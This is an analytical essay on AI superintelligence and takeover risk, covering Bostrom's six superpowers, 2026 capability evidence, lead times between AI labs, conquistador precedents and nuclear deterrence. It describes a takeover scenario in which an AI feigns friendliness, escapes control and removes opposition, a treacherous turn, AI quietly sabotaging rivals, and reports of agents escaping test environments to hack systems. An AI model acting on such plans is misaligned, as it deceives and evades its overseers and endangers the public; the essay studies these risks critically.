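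A collective superintelligence has to vastly outperform every existing mind or organisation across many general fields, according to the EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence*. How much a group gains from its size depends on the task. *Superintelligence 5*, the discussion guide to Bostrom's chapter on the three forms of superintelligence, gives the example of finding a fact on the internet. Suppose this takes a person 50 to 70 seconds. Someone ten times as fast would need about six seconds. Ten ordinary people who searched separately, and stopped when one of them succeeded, would still need about 52. But if there were a thousand facts to find, the ten people could divide up the list and finish as soon as the one fast person.

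Science may be closer to the first case. One reader of the guide compared four lists of important advances and calculated that advances per scientist fell a thousandfold or more between 1800 and 2000, while the number of scientists probably grew by about as much. The reader blamed the way scientists share and notice each other's work. Others replied that earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries. A collective of AI systems could greatly reduce the problem of sharing and noticing work, since its members could read everything the others wrote, but it couldn't make the remaining discoveries easier.

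Quality is the hardest form of superintelligence to picture. Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* cites the psychologist Gary Klein's finding that people's mental simulations handle only about three causes and six steps. Three causes form three pairs that can interact, and thirty causes form 435. A person could work through 435 pairs on paper but could never keep them all in mind at once. A system that could keep them all in mind might see a solution that the person would not find even with unlimited time.

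Bostrom argues that the three forms of superintelligence could eventually achieve the same things, because each could build the other two, though they differ in what they can do directly. The fast mind, for example, could spend what felt like centuries designing a better mind.

### The advantages of being digital

According to Bostrom's figures, electronic components work about ten million times as fast as neurons, and signals travel between them about two million times as fast. A computer also doesn't have to fit inside a skull, so it can be as large as a building.

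These ratios describe parts, and a whole system thinks far more slowly than its parts switch. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that he expected powerful AI to work at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He imagined millions of copies, each more intelligent than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, and called them "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". A million copies at ten times human speed would do ten million years of human thinking every year. This picture combines all three of Bostrom's forms of superintelligence. Amodei used the same definition of powerful AI in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a later essay on the risks.

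The software advantages may matter more. Training a surgeon takes more than ten years and produces only one surgeon, while a company that has trained an AI system can run as many copies as its chips allow. The company can also change one copy and keep the original, so it can go back if an experiment fails. Some kinds of AI could share memories directly, so that all copies would know what one had learned.

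Copies could also share goals, which would save them much of the effort that people put into contracts, supervision and office politics. But copying a system doesn't guarantee shared goals. Two copies with the same instructions have opposing interests if each tries to earn as much as possible for its own customer.

### Six powers

*Superintelligence 8*, the guide to Bostrom's chapter on cognitive superpowers, lists six abilities that would help an AI take control of the world. Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined ability of everyone else. An AI that was brilliant at hacking would not have a hacking superpower if defenders had equally good AI.

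| Power | What it would achieve | How it could bring the others |
|---|---|---|
| Improving intelligence | A more capable system | The AI could give itself the skills it lacks |
| Strategy | Distant goals, despite opposition | It would show which ability to build next |
| Social manipulation | Support from people, and escape from their control | Supporters could provide money, computers and access |
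| Hacking | Other people's hardware, money and infrastructure, and escape from control | More hardware could run more copies |
| Technology research | Military force, surveillance and space transport | Better chips and instruments would speed up other work |
| Economic productivity | Money | Money buys chips, staff and research |

Bostrom gives the first example in the last column, that an AI good at AI research might build itself social skills. The other entries follow the same reasoning. All of them depend on the assumption that one strong ability is enough to acquire the rest, which Reed would dispute for any skill that requires practice in the outside world.

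### What AI had shown by December 2026

The most impressive results are in mathematics, which is part of technology research. In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Retraction Watch reported that the company withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, so it solved or made progress on roughly one in eleven. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), the LessWrong writer djbinder looked at the 100 open problems that mathematicians discuss most and found that 32 had been resolved in six months, more than between 1992 and 2025.

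In mathematics, AI may therefore be close to outperforming everyone else combined. But Bostrom's list covers weapons, surveillance and spacecraft, which somebody has to build and test. Likewise, Insilico's drug candidate will spend years in trials, no matter how quickly AI designed it.

Some of the same mathematical skill helps in breaking codes. In July 2026, *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported two attacks that Anthropic researchers found with Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The other is a new attack on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected any system in use.

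According to *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), the HAWK attack takes a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, so anyone can check it by running the code and seeing whether it recovers the keys. The AES attack is harder to confirm because it only reduces the work needed. Even a computer-checked proof may need human experts to make sure it proves the right statement.

In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They did not name the algorithms or disclose their methods. They said that they saw no immediate threat to the public and that the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers were unaffected. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, according to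 The Record.

This is strong evidence that AI can find flaws cryptographers had missed. It is weaker evidence of a superpower in Bostrom's sense, because two rival companies made such discoveries independently, and both told the US government before anyone had used them.

Breaking into computers also requires other skills, and AI has some of them. Reuters reported in December that OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed cases in which AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. In August, OpenAI had said that it could have reacted sooner to prevent a hack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026). Both companies also backed an open letter whose signatories expected AI attacks to become more frequent and more complicated in the following months, but thought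 that defenders who acted quickly could use AI to repair weaknesses that had built up over years.

The best evidence on AI's power to improve intelligence is METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. But people still did the most important parts of the work, and no AI was outpacing the rest of the field by itself.

Persuasion is easier to test than most of these abilities, because researchers can ask people what they think before and after a conversation. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4. When the researchers gave GPT-4 basic facts about its opponent, such as age and political leaning, it was more persuasive than human debaters in 64% of the cases where the two were not equally persuasive. Without those facts, it did about as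 well as people.

In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, while tailoring arguments to the individual made much less difference. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

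Both experiments measured opinions that people could change without losing anything. Social manipulation in Bostrom's sense would require getting a particular person, such as a guard or an official, to act against their duty, perhaps for months, while others tried to talk them out of it. The experiments make such manipulation more plausible, but they don't come close to testing it.

The clearest figure for AI's economic productivity is the combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, which had reached $100 billion by July 2026. That revenue would have to double about ten times to match the output of the rest of the world economy, assuming the rest did not grow. People run both companies, so their revenue measures how useful AI is but is weak evidence of how well an AI could do business for itself.

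Money is also less secure than most of the other powers, because a fortune on paper is worth something only as long as other people honour it. Readers of *Superintelligence 8* discussed an AI that traded shares so well that it acquired much of the world's wealth. One of them objected that governments would close the stock markets first. An AI that relied on money would therefore also need political support, or the means to do without it.

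The evidence is weakest for strategy. In 2022, Meta's program Cicero ranked in the top 10% of players in an online league of Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances and often betray them. In 2026, leading models learned to play the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3. But those games have fixed rules and end quickly. A plan to gain power in the real world would take months or years against opponents who could change the rules, and nobody could test it by running it many times.

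### The powers that a takeover would need

Bostrom combines the six powers in a scenario with four phases.

| Phase | What happens | Powers it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Before the critical point | Researchers build an AI that becomes more and more useful for improving itself | Some ability at AI research |
| Recursive self-improvement | The AI does most of the work and causes an intelligence explosion | Improving intelligence, which may bring the other five |
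| Covert preparation | The AI makes a long-term plan, pretends to be friendly, and escapes from human control if it needs to | Strategy and social manipulation, and perhaps hacking |
| Open action | The AI carries out its plan and removes any opposition | Technology research, and whatever else the plan requires |

The second phase matters most because the AI then acquires any powers it still lacks. Without an explosion, it would enter the third phase with the uneven abilities of a real system, such as surprising skill at mathematics but perhaps only a mediocre ability to keep a secret for a year. The scenario also assumes that the AI has goals people would oppose and that nobody notices in time.

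Bostrom argues that a patient, united civilisation without rivals could eventually spread through much of the reachable universe with no more than human intelligence. An AI would therefore need superpowers mainly to overcome opposition from others.

### Whether more intelligence brings more power

Bostrom claims that slightly better brains gave humans their dominant position. Davis objects that a much larger increase in brain size and complexity before humans appeared had no such effect. A superintelligence might then be to us what an elephant is to a mouse, with a far bigger brain but no comparable advantage in power. If humans owe their power mainly to language and shared knowledge, an AI's ability to copy itself and share memories might matter more than how intelligent each copy is.

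Sotala approached the question through research on human experts. He treats intelligence as the ability to learn, from as little data as possible, which actions will best achieve one's goals. Experts do this mainly by recognising patterns. In one of Klein's cases, a fire officer took a crew into a house to put out a kitchen fire. The water had little effect, and the room was strangely hot and quiet. The officer felt something was wrong and ordered everyone out. Moments later, the floor collapsed into a burning basement nobody had known about. The officer had unconsciously compared the fire with many earlier ones, and at first attributed the decision to extrasensory perception.

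People develop this kind of skill only if they find out whether they were right. Weather forecasters make similar predictions every day and soon see the result, so they become good at it. Intelligence analysts face a different problem each time and may never learn the answer, so experience helps them much less.

When a situation is unfamiliar, experts simulate it in their heads. To show how much this can achieve, Sotala cites a forecasting tournament run by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, in which the best participants became known as superforecasters. Tetlock used the Brier score, which is 0 for perfect forecasts and 0.5 for someone who always answers 50%. The last column shows the probability a forecaster would have to assign to the correct answer on every question to earn each score.

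| Forecasters | Brier score | Equivalent probability |
|---|---|---|
| Someone who always answers 50% | 0.50 | 50% |
| Other participants, first year | 0.37 | 57% |
| Superforecasters, first year | 0.25 | 65% |
| Superforecasters, second year | 0.07 | 81% |

Superforecasters also predicted events 300 days away better than other forecasters predicted events 100 days away. Many of them spent only a few hours a day on the task, so they probably didn't consider vastly more causes than the others. Sotala concludes that a modest improvement in simulation can let someone predict much further ahead. An AI could do better still by investigating many causes at once and combining the results, whereas a person has to work on one question at a time.

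It would still need pattern recognition to learn how each part of the simulation behaves. How predictable something is depends partly on who is predicting it. Weather forecasting was mostly guesswork until meteorologists had a good theory. Sotala suspects that individual behaviour could become more predictable in the same way, since simple programs could already judge people's personalities from their Facebook likes slightly better than their friends could.

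### Where prediction stops

Some things would stay unpredictable for any mind. In a chaotic system such as the weather, small errors in the first measurements grow until they make the forecast useless, and extra intelligence can't replace the missing precision. If the error doubles every day and the forecast becomes useless once the error has grown a thousandfold, the forecast lasts about ten days. Measurements a thousand times as precise would extend it to about twenty days, and another ten days would require another thousandfold improvement.

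Predictions about human affairs have similar limits. Tetlock's forecasters did little better than chance on events three to five years away. Sotala repeats a thought experiment by Klein and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman: if the embryos that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female, the twentieth century would have been very different, but nobody can work out how. However, people can often predict what follows from a surprise. Superforecasters showed no ability to foresee attacks like those of 11 September 2001, but they could forecast how governments would respond to such an attack.

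Sotala therefore compares a superintelligence to a strong board game player, who can't calculate the whole game from the first move but can win by responding better than the opponent to whatever happens. He rejects the idea of a mastermind who plans for every possibility in advance.

He still sees a lot of room for useful intelligence above the human level. The size of the birth canal, the brain's energy use and the speed of nerve signals all limit human intelligence, but these limits are unrelated to how useful more intelligence would be. It would be a strange coincidence if the benefits ran out exactly where these limits apply.

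He also cites an American study that followed more than 5,000 exceptionally talented young people.

| Group | Earned a doctorate | Earned a patent |
|---|---|---|
| General population | About 1% | 1% |
| Lowest quarter of the top 1% in ability | 20% | 3.8% |
| Highest quarter of the top 1% | 32% | 7.5% |
| Top 1 in 10,000 | – | 19% |

The benefits clearly continue to the top of the human range, though some of the difference may come from the schools and encouragement that very talented children receive. The figures don't cover anything beyond that range. They also measure success within a society that rewards such talent, which isn't the same as power over that society.

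Sotala and Reed disagree about how an AI would get the feedback it needs. Sotala points out that chess players improve mainly by studying published games and guessing the next move, and thinks an AI could learn social skills from the huge online record of human interaction. Reed replies, in effect, that this record contains few complete negotiations with their results. Each is probably right about different skills, because the internet is full of ordinary conversation but contains few of the private talks that decide who holds power.

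Sotala became more cautious about speed. In an early draft of the paper, Sotala (2016) considered it plausible that AI systems could become major or even dominant actors within days or weeks. Sotala dropped that claim from the revised abstract, which says only that AI could substantially improve on human intelligence. The conclusion still allows that the change could be very fast if it required only larger simulations and more of them at once.

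### Marginal returns to intelligence

Amodei proposed asking how much greater intelligence helps with a particular task, and over what period. He calls this extra benefit the marginal return to intelligence, an idea he borrowed from economics. For example, an air force that has run out of planes gains nothing by hiring more pilots, and a laboratory waiting for its cells to grow gains little from a cleverer scientist.

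He lists five things that can hold it down:

- The outside world moves at its own speed, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- Some systems are chaotic, so even a very powerful AI could predict only slightly further ahead.
- Laws, habits and the need to avoid harming people rule out many shortcuts.
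- Physical laws set limits on things like the speed of signals and the density of chips.

Most of these limits weaken with time. An intelligent system could invent a way to use cells in a dish for experiments that once required live animals, or help to build a bigger particle accelerator. Amodei expects the limits to hold intelligence back severely at first, and expects it to get around more and more of them over time, though never the laws of physics.

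The fourth limit applies mainly to an AI that respects it. Amodei assumes the AI will respect it, because his essay is about the benefits of AI. An AI that was trying to seize power wouldn't wait for a clinical trial or a building permit. It would still have to wait for concrete to set and, unlike a helpful AI, it would face people trying to stop it.

Amodei's main example of high returns is biology, his own field. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, accounts for more than half of progress. A small number of researchers make these discoveries, often several each, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many of the discoveries could also have come sooner. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Amodei thinks that with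 many more talented researchers, such discoveries could come at least ten times as often. He leads a company that sells AI, but readers can check his argument against the public history of CRISPR.

The economist Benjamin Jones turned the idea into a model. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, divides research into tasks that all have to get done, so the slowest hold back the rest. In his main example, the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5. People's work accounts for two-thirds of research spending at the start, and machines account for the other third. If AI and other machines became infinitely good at everything they did, the increase in the speed of research would be:

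Largest speed-up = 1 / (share of the original spending that went on work people still have to do)²

| Share of people's research tasks that AI takes over | Largest speed-up |
|---|---|
| None | 2.25 times |
| 25% | 4 times |
| 50% | 9 times |
| 90% | 225 times |

If AI takes over a quarter of people's tasks, for example, the rest accounts for half of the original spending, so research can become at most 4 times as fast (1 divided by the square of a half). The number of tasks AI can do matters most, and beyond a certain point, how well it does them hardly matters. These limits are generous, because they assume that telescopes and laboratory equipment become infinitely good too. If AI took over none of people's tasks and did only half of what machines do now, infinite intelligence would speed up research by 44%.

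Jones has some evidence that the bottlenecks are this strong. An earlier study of hundreds of scientific and technical fields produced about the same elasticity for the typical field, though it compared teams of people, not machines. He also observes that a computer can do in a minute a calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics hasn't advanced at nearly that rate.

The model fits the pattern of 2026 fairly well. Pure mathematics is nearly all thinking, and dozens of old problems were solved that year. Drug development involves far more experiments and still takes years. But Jones's figures describe the first effect on research as a whole. They don't limit how much damage an AI could do with a single discovery, such as a flaw in a widely used code.

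### Which powers are still extrapolation

The evidence is stronger for some of the six powers than for others, and Sotala's point about feedback explains much of the difference. The evidence is strongest where AI can check its own work quickly, as in mathematics and code-breaking. Other kinds of hacking come next, because the AI soon finds out whether it got in. The evidence that AI can improve AI is also good for tasks with clear answers, but much weaker for choosing what to work on.

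There is real evidence that AI can persuade people, but it comes only from short conversations with little at stake. We extrapolate when we claim that an AI could win and keep the loyalty of people who had reason to distrust it, outproduce the rest of the economy, or outmanoeuvre governments for years. AI systems may become able to do all three, but success at proving theorems is poor evidence that they will.

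The powers an AI would need for covert preparation in Bostrom's scenario are therefore mostly the ones with the least evidence. This is only partly reassuring, because an AI that could break into almost any computer might be able to read its opponents' plans and messages, and would then need much less skill at predicting what they would do.

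## How large a lead gives decisive power

An AI's powers are much less of a threat to rivals who have them too, so a project's advantage depends on how long it has a power before anyone else gets it. Bostrom therefore compares the length of the takeoff with the gap between the leading project and the next one. According to *Superintelligence 7* (Katja Grace, 2014), the guide to his chapter on the subject, leaders in past technology races were usually a few months to a few years ahead.

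Suppose the gap is three months.

| Length of takeoff | Leader's position when the follower starts |
|---|---|
| One week | Finished twelve weeks earlier |
| One year | A quarter of the time has passed |
| Ten years | One-fortieth of the time has passed |

A follower has no chance to compete in a one-week takeoff, while several projects would go through a ten-year takeoff almost side by side. A one-year takeoff is harder to judge, because it may speed up as it goes. Ten doublings of ability would take about a year if the first took six months and each later one took half as long as the one before. When the leader completed the tenth, a follower three months behind would have completed only about two, so the leader would be about 256 times as capable.

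### What three months are worth

At the normal pace of research, a three-month lead puts the leader's system three months of progress ahead of its rival's. If both projects double their pace, the same lead amounts to six months of normal progress, and at ten times the pace it amounts to thirty months. But the follower will still reach the leader's current level in three months.

The leader could use those three months to improve its own software, look for flaws in other people's systems or plan its next moves, since all of this needs only computers. But it could build very little in that time. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, uses estimates of 2.5 to 6.5 years to build a chip factory and 1.25 to 5.5 years to build a data centre. A leader that spent the three months on weapons research might therefore produce excellent designs but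 hardly any weapons.

In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, Govind Pimpale counts an advantage as decisive if its holder could, and plausibly would, stop everyone else from developing stronger technology while continuing to develop its own. A leader that found a way to halve the speed of its follower's research would extend its lead by a month of progress every two months. Pimpale expects anyone who wants to dominate to use the first method that works, because waiting for a better one gives rivals time to catch up.

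### Secrecy, copying, theft and suppliers

A follower doesn't have to repeat all of the leader's research if it can copy or steal the results. Bostrom thought even a follower that watched the leader closely might need months to change its approach. One reader of Grace's guide asked why a government that could see a rival's code wouldn't just run it. Another replied that the government might take a while to accept that its own approach was losing, and that the code might not suit its computers.

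Openness also narrows the gap. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom warned that sharing source code and scientific results could make competition tighter around the time advanced AI arrives. However, a company that keeps its best work secret earns less from it. A company known to be ahead also attracts staff and investors more easily, and more users may give it more data to learn from.

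Shared suppliers usually help the follower. If two companies buy from the same chipmaker, neither gets far ahead through better chips, although the richer one can buy more of them. Governments can change this by restricting sales. In the November issue of *The Epoch Brief*, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. If Chinese developers stole the best American model, they would eliminate the American lead in software but have about a seventh as much computing power to run it on.

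### The gaps in late 2026

The easiest gap to measure is between the best commercial models and the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, takes an open model's score and looks up when a public closed model first reached it. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, did much the same for cybersecurity at Epoch AI, and so did the British government's AI Security Institute in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

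| Source | Ability | How far behind open-weight models were |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | 93 days (best model, from China); 177 days (best American model) |
| Epoch AI, average since January 2026 | General | 4 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4–7 months |

AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so the gap seemed to be narrowing. Epoch AI found a longer gap in October, but the two groups use different tests, so this doesn't show that the gap widened again. The gap also depends on the date of measurement. The Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was only 64 days behind when it came out on 4 November, but the gap grows by a day each day until a better open model replaces it.

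If AI progress in general has doubled its pace, as METR estimated for Anthropic, a 93-day lead equals about six months of progress at the old rate. That might matter a great deal to a company that relies on open models to defend its network. But it is little help in judging who could dominate the world, because that depends on the leader's closest rival.

The closest rivals are much closer than that. *The Epoch Brief* for October (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tied for first place on both Epoch AI's general index and its cybersecurity index. Google's Gemini 4 Argon was three points behind them on the general index. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 set a new record, five points above the October leaders.

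All these figures describe public models, and Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. A secret lead could therefore be longer than any of these figures. But Anthropic and OpenAI each used unreleased models to find weaknesses in widely used cryptography, and announced them together. That suggests their private systems were also fairly close, at least in cryptography.

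### Kokotajlo's case for a single winner

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that one project could get far enough ahead to dominate even if leads are this short and progress is gradual. He accepted Christiano's picture of a future like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, and still gave at least a 30% chance that a single project would be able to take over the world.

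Kokotajlo began by claiming that in the last 300 years, a country thirty years ahead of everyone else could have conquered them all. Iron steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. He also borrowed the chess rating system, in which a player 400 points ahead wins about 90% of the time, and guessed that the Germany of 1939 would have been about 400 points ahead of the entire world of 1910. If history runs 10 to 100 times faster, a thirty-year lead shrinks to between three years and about four months.

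It was harder to explain how a project could get that far ahead without inventing more than the rest of the world combined. Kokotajlo answered that it could use everyone else's published ideas as well as its own secret ones. Suppose the world publishes 100 ideas a year, the leader keeps another five to itself, and the runner-up keeps three. After four years, the leader has 420 ideas and the runner-up has 412. The leader has produced fewer than 5% of all the ideas, and its lead is still growing.

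He expected secrets to be fairly safe because people and institutions would leak at about the same rate as before, even while research ran many times faster. Soviet spies worked inside the Manhattan Project, yet the Soviet Union took four more years to build a bomb. This comparison is weaker than it looks because the Soviet Union needed reactors and nuclear material as well as the design, whereas someone who steals a finished AI model needs only chips to run it.

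In his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo reported a more serious mistake of his own, which was to confuse a lead measured in ideas with one measured in time. The eight ideas in the example give a lead of about four weeks, because the runner-up gains 103 a year. If the world starts to publish 1,000 ideas a year, the same eight give a lead of three days. Even if both projects also produce ten times as many secret ideas, the lead after another year is only ten days.

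He compares the projects to two identical cars that speed up as they join a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. This corresponds to projects that rely entirely on their own work, as in the three-month example. If most of the acceleration comes from a wind that pushes both cars, the gap in seconds shrinks.

The answer therefore depends on how much of the important research one company does in private. Kokotajlo still thought that a share of about 30% at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough for decisive power. No company may have come close to that share when academic papers drove most of the field, but it becomes more plausible as AI takes over research inside a few companies.

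Christiano objected in Grace's guide that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world, making it equivalent to a ten-trillion-dollar effort. Today's leading AI companies start with much larger budgets. Anthropic was spending nearly $10 billion a quarter on computing and infrastructure in late 2026, or nearly $40 billion a year, so it would have to become about 250 times as productive to match a $10 trillion effort.

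A reader replied that a project only has to defeat the forces that could stop it, not outproduce everyone. Christiano thought governments were more likely to seize a dominant company's property than the company was to seize theirs, but he accepted that a major country could pull ahead and win a war easily. Kokotajlo replied that a company, perhaps one already controlled by its own AI, might take over such a country's government through lobbying and political campaigns, without fighting it.

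### When a head start compounds

Sytsma's report for RAND tests a similar question with a model of two rival economies. One gets a head start in technology, in the use of AI and in hardware. The head start then fades, and the simulation shows whether the follower catches up over twenty years. These are the results when investment adjusts quickly:

| Head start | Follower catches up | Gap persists or grows, but stays below 100-fold | Leader's income reaches 100 times the follower's |
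|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20% | 34% | 46% |
| 6 months | 20% | 27% | 53% |
| 12 months | 21% | 23% | 57% |
| 24 months | 22% | 16% | 62% |

These percentages depend on the range Sytsma assumed for one number, so they aren't probabilities. That number determines whether a technology lead shrinks or reinforces itself. Sytsma drew it uniformly from between −0.3 and 0.5, so about five in eight runs had a self-reinforcing lead by assumption. Those runs produced 96% of the 100-fold gaps.

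The comparison between rows is more informative, because it shows that a head start eight times as long made extreme gaps more common but hardly changed how often the follower caught up. In this model, strong enough feedback can make even a short lead permanent, while a long lead can disappear without it. Even when the lead reinforced itself, the 100-fold gap took about ten years on average to appear. Sytsma also stresses that economic dominance wouldn't necessarily bring military dominance.

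### The conquistadors

Kokotajlo thinks people overestimate how strong a conqueror has to be. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020), he describes three small European forces that defeated much larger powers.

| Commander | Force | Result | What else helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernán Cortés | About 500 men in 1519 | Took the Aztec capital in 1521 | Local allies, smallpox |
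| Francisco Pizarro | 168 soldiers in 1532 | Seized the Inca emperor; Spanish control was complete by 1572 | Civil war, plague, local allies |
| Afonso de Albuquerque | Usually about 1,000 men | Held key ports around the Indian Ocean by 1513 | Local allies, better ships |

The Europeans had better technology, but not overwhelmingly so, and some of Afonso's opponents had more cannons than he did. Kokotajlo doubts that 500 local warriors with Cortés's equipment and training could have conquered Mexico. He attributes much of the Europeans' success to their skill in strategy and diplomacy. They knew how to find allies and when they could get away with breaking a promise. An AI might likewise win by being somewhat better than its opponents at planning and persuasion, without any miraculous weapon.

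The Spaniards did only a small part of the fighting, which is an obvious objection to the precedent. In the final assault on the Aztec capital, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies, so Spaniards made up roughly 1% of his army. Kokotajlo thinks this reliance on allies makes the precedent more relevant. He imagines a war between human factions in which one side takes advice from an AI, and the AI ends up in charge.

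Disease is a stronger objection. After readers raised it, Kokotajlo added that such conquests might require "times of chaos & disruption", but he withdrew this concession after reading three long histories. Afonso had no plague to help him, but he also attempted much less, since he wanted to control trade rather than rule the empires behind the ports.

Kokotajlo thinks the conquerors got their skill from experience. Pizarro could learn from Cortés, and the Portuguese had been taking ports along the African coast for a century. But the first AI to attempt a takeover would have no earlier attempts to learn from. Kokotajlo suggests that greater intelligence might make up for this, but the evidence for AI ability is weakest for strategy over months or years. Modern governments would also have AI advisers, perhaps only months behind the attacker.

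### Why a catastrophe needs less than domination

Sotala argues that people worry too much about the point at which an AI could rule the world. *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, his summary of a longer paper, introduces the term "major strategic advantage" for enough technological or other superiority to pose a catastrophic risk to human society. He counts an event as catastrophic if it does serious damage worldwide and kills at least ten million people.

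An AI could reach this level without being superintelligent. Sotala calls the abilities it would need crucial capabilities, and discusses three: biological warfare, cyberwarfare and social manipulation. How good the AI would have to be at these depends on the world's defences. A system that could design a dangerous virus would be a much smaller threat to a world that could produce a vaccine within days.

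A ruler has to defeat every serious opponent and then keep control, while an attacker may need to succeed only once. The leader of a nuclear power, for example, can already start a world war with ordinary human intelligence.

Bostrom calls the moment when an AI stops pretending to cooperate the treacherous turn, and usually places it after the AI has become strong enough to take over. Sotala points out that competition between AI systems could make it happen earlier. Suppose an AI has a 10% chance of success if it acts now and a 50% chance if it waits a year, but there is a 90% chance that a rival AI will move first during that year. Waiting then gives it only a 5% chance, so it might act now. Even if it failed to take over, it could kill millions of people.

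A long lead does little to prevent this kind of disaster, because the danger can come from systems well behind the leader. Bogaart and colleagues report that GLM-5.3, the most capable open-weight model in cybersecurity in October, built working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. It inferred the flaws from fixes that hadn't yet reached users. CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI, found that the safeguards of an earlier version, GLM-5.2, didn't stop it from helping to develop such attacks. AISI therefore describes the gap as time for defenders to prepare before anyone can download a model with the same abilities.

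### Nuclear weapons, distance and factories

The Aztecs had no way to strike back at Spain, but anyone trying to dominate the world today would risk nuclear retaliation. A nuclear power deters attack if enough of its weapons would survive to do unacceptable damage in return. In *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that superintelligence would provide a decisive economic and military advantage. That advantage would be decisive against a nuclear power only if it were enough to defeat or bypass this deterrent.

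Pimpale lists several ways to defeat a nuclear deterrent. The attacker could kill or cut off the leaders who would order retaliation, destroy the weapons before anyone could fire them, or protect itself with missile defences and shelters. The United States briefly faced no such deterrent after 1945, when it alone had atomic bombs.

An attacker who tries to destroy the weapons before they can be used must succeed almost perfectly. Suppose a country has ten missile submarines at sea and the attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all ten is only 60%. If the chance for each submarine is 99%, the chance of destroying all ten rises to 90%, but that still leaves a one in ten chance that at least one survives and fires. The attacker couldn't rehearse the whole operation, and Pimpale notes that a new weapon may not work properly outside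 the laboratory.

The attacker would also need sensors and weapons close to submarines in several oceans and mobile launchers across a continent. Missile defences and shelters for a whole population would take years to build, however quickly an AI designed them, so a three-month lead would run out long before they were finished. Even if the attack worked, the attacker would need people or machines on the ground to control the defeated countries.

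The main reply is that software could do what would otherwise require factories. An AI might break into the systems that detect an attack or pass on orders to retaliate. The cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found make this more plausible, though the companies haven't said which algorithms are affected. But an attacker couldn't use such a flaw as a threat, because the other side would repair it once they knew about it. Pimpale distinguishes these covert capabilities from public ones, such as nuclear weapons, which can force an opponent to back down without being used. An attacker relying on a covert capability would have to risk its own survival on a method it had never fully tested.

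An AI acting for itself might take that risk more readily than a government would. It has no citizens to protect, so the threat of retaliation might not deter it. But it would still need electricity and chips. Nearly three-quarters of the world's recent AI computing power is in one country, so a nuclear war could destroy much of what such an AI runs on.

Deterrence also does little against a takeover that never looks like an attack. In one of Sotala's scenarios, companies and governments hand over more and more decisions to AI because it does the work well, until they can no longer manage without it. In another, a company follows an AI adviser that quietly sabotages its rivals' projects. No government would launch missiles because a ministry had started to rely on AI software, and nuclear weapons offer no protection if the people who control them already trust the AI's advice.

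## What developers and governments choose before anyone is far ahead

Once a government depends on an AI's advice, or an AI is strong enough to resist people, it may be too late to add safeguards. The time to choose them is while no company or country is far ahead. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) maps the choices with a fault tree, a diagram that engineers use to study accidents at nuclear power plants. An engineer starts from the accident and works backwards to the events that would have to combine to cause it.

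In this tree, a superintelligence causes a catastrophe only if six conditions all hold.

| Condition | Decisions that could prevent it |
|---|---|
| A takeoff to superintelligence is possible | None |
| Somebody builds an AI that can start the takeoff | Boards that review risky research |
| Containment fails | Confining the AI, using other AI systems to restrain it, or enhancing human abilities |
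| People fail to give the AI safe goals | More safety research |
| The AI doesn't make its own goals safe | None in the model |
| Nothing deters the AI from causing harm | None in the model |

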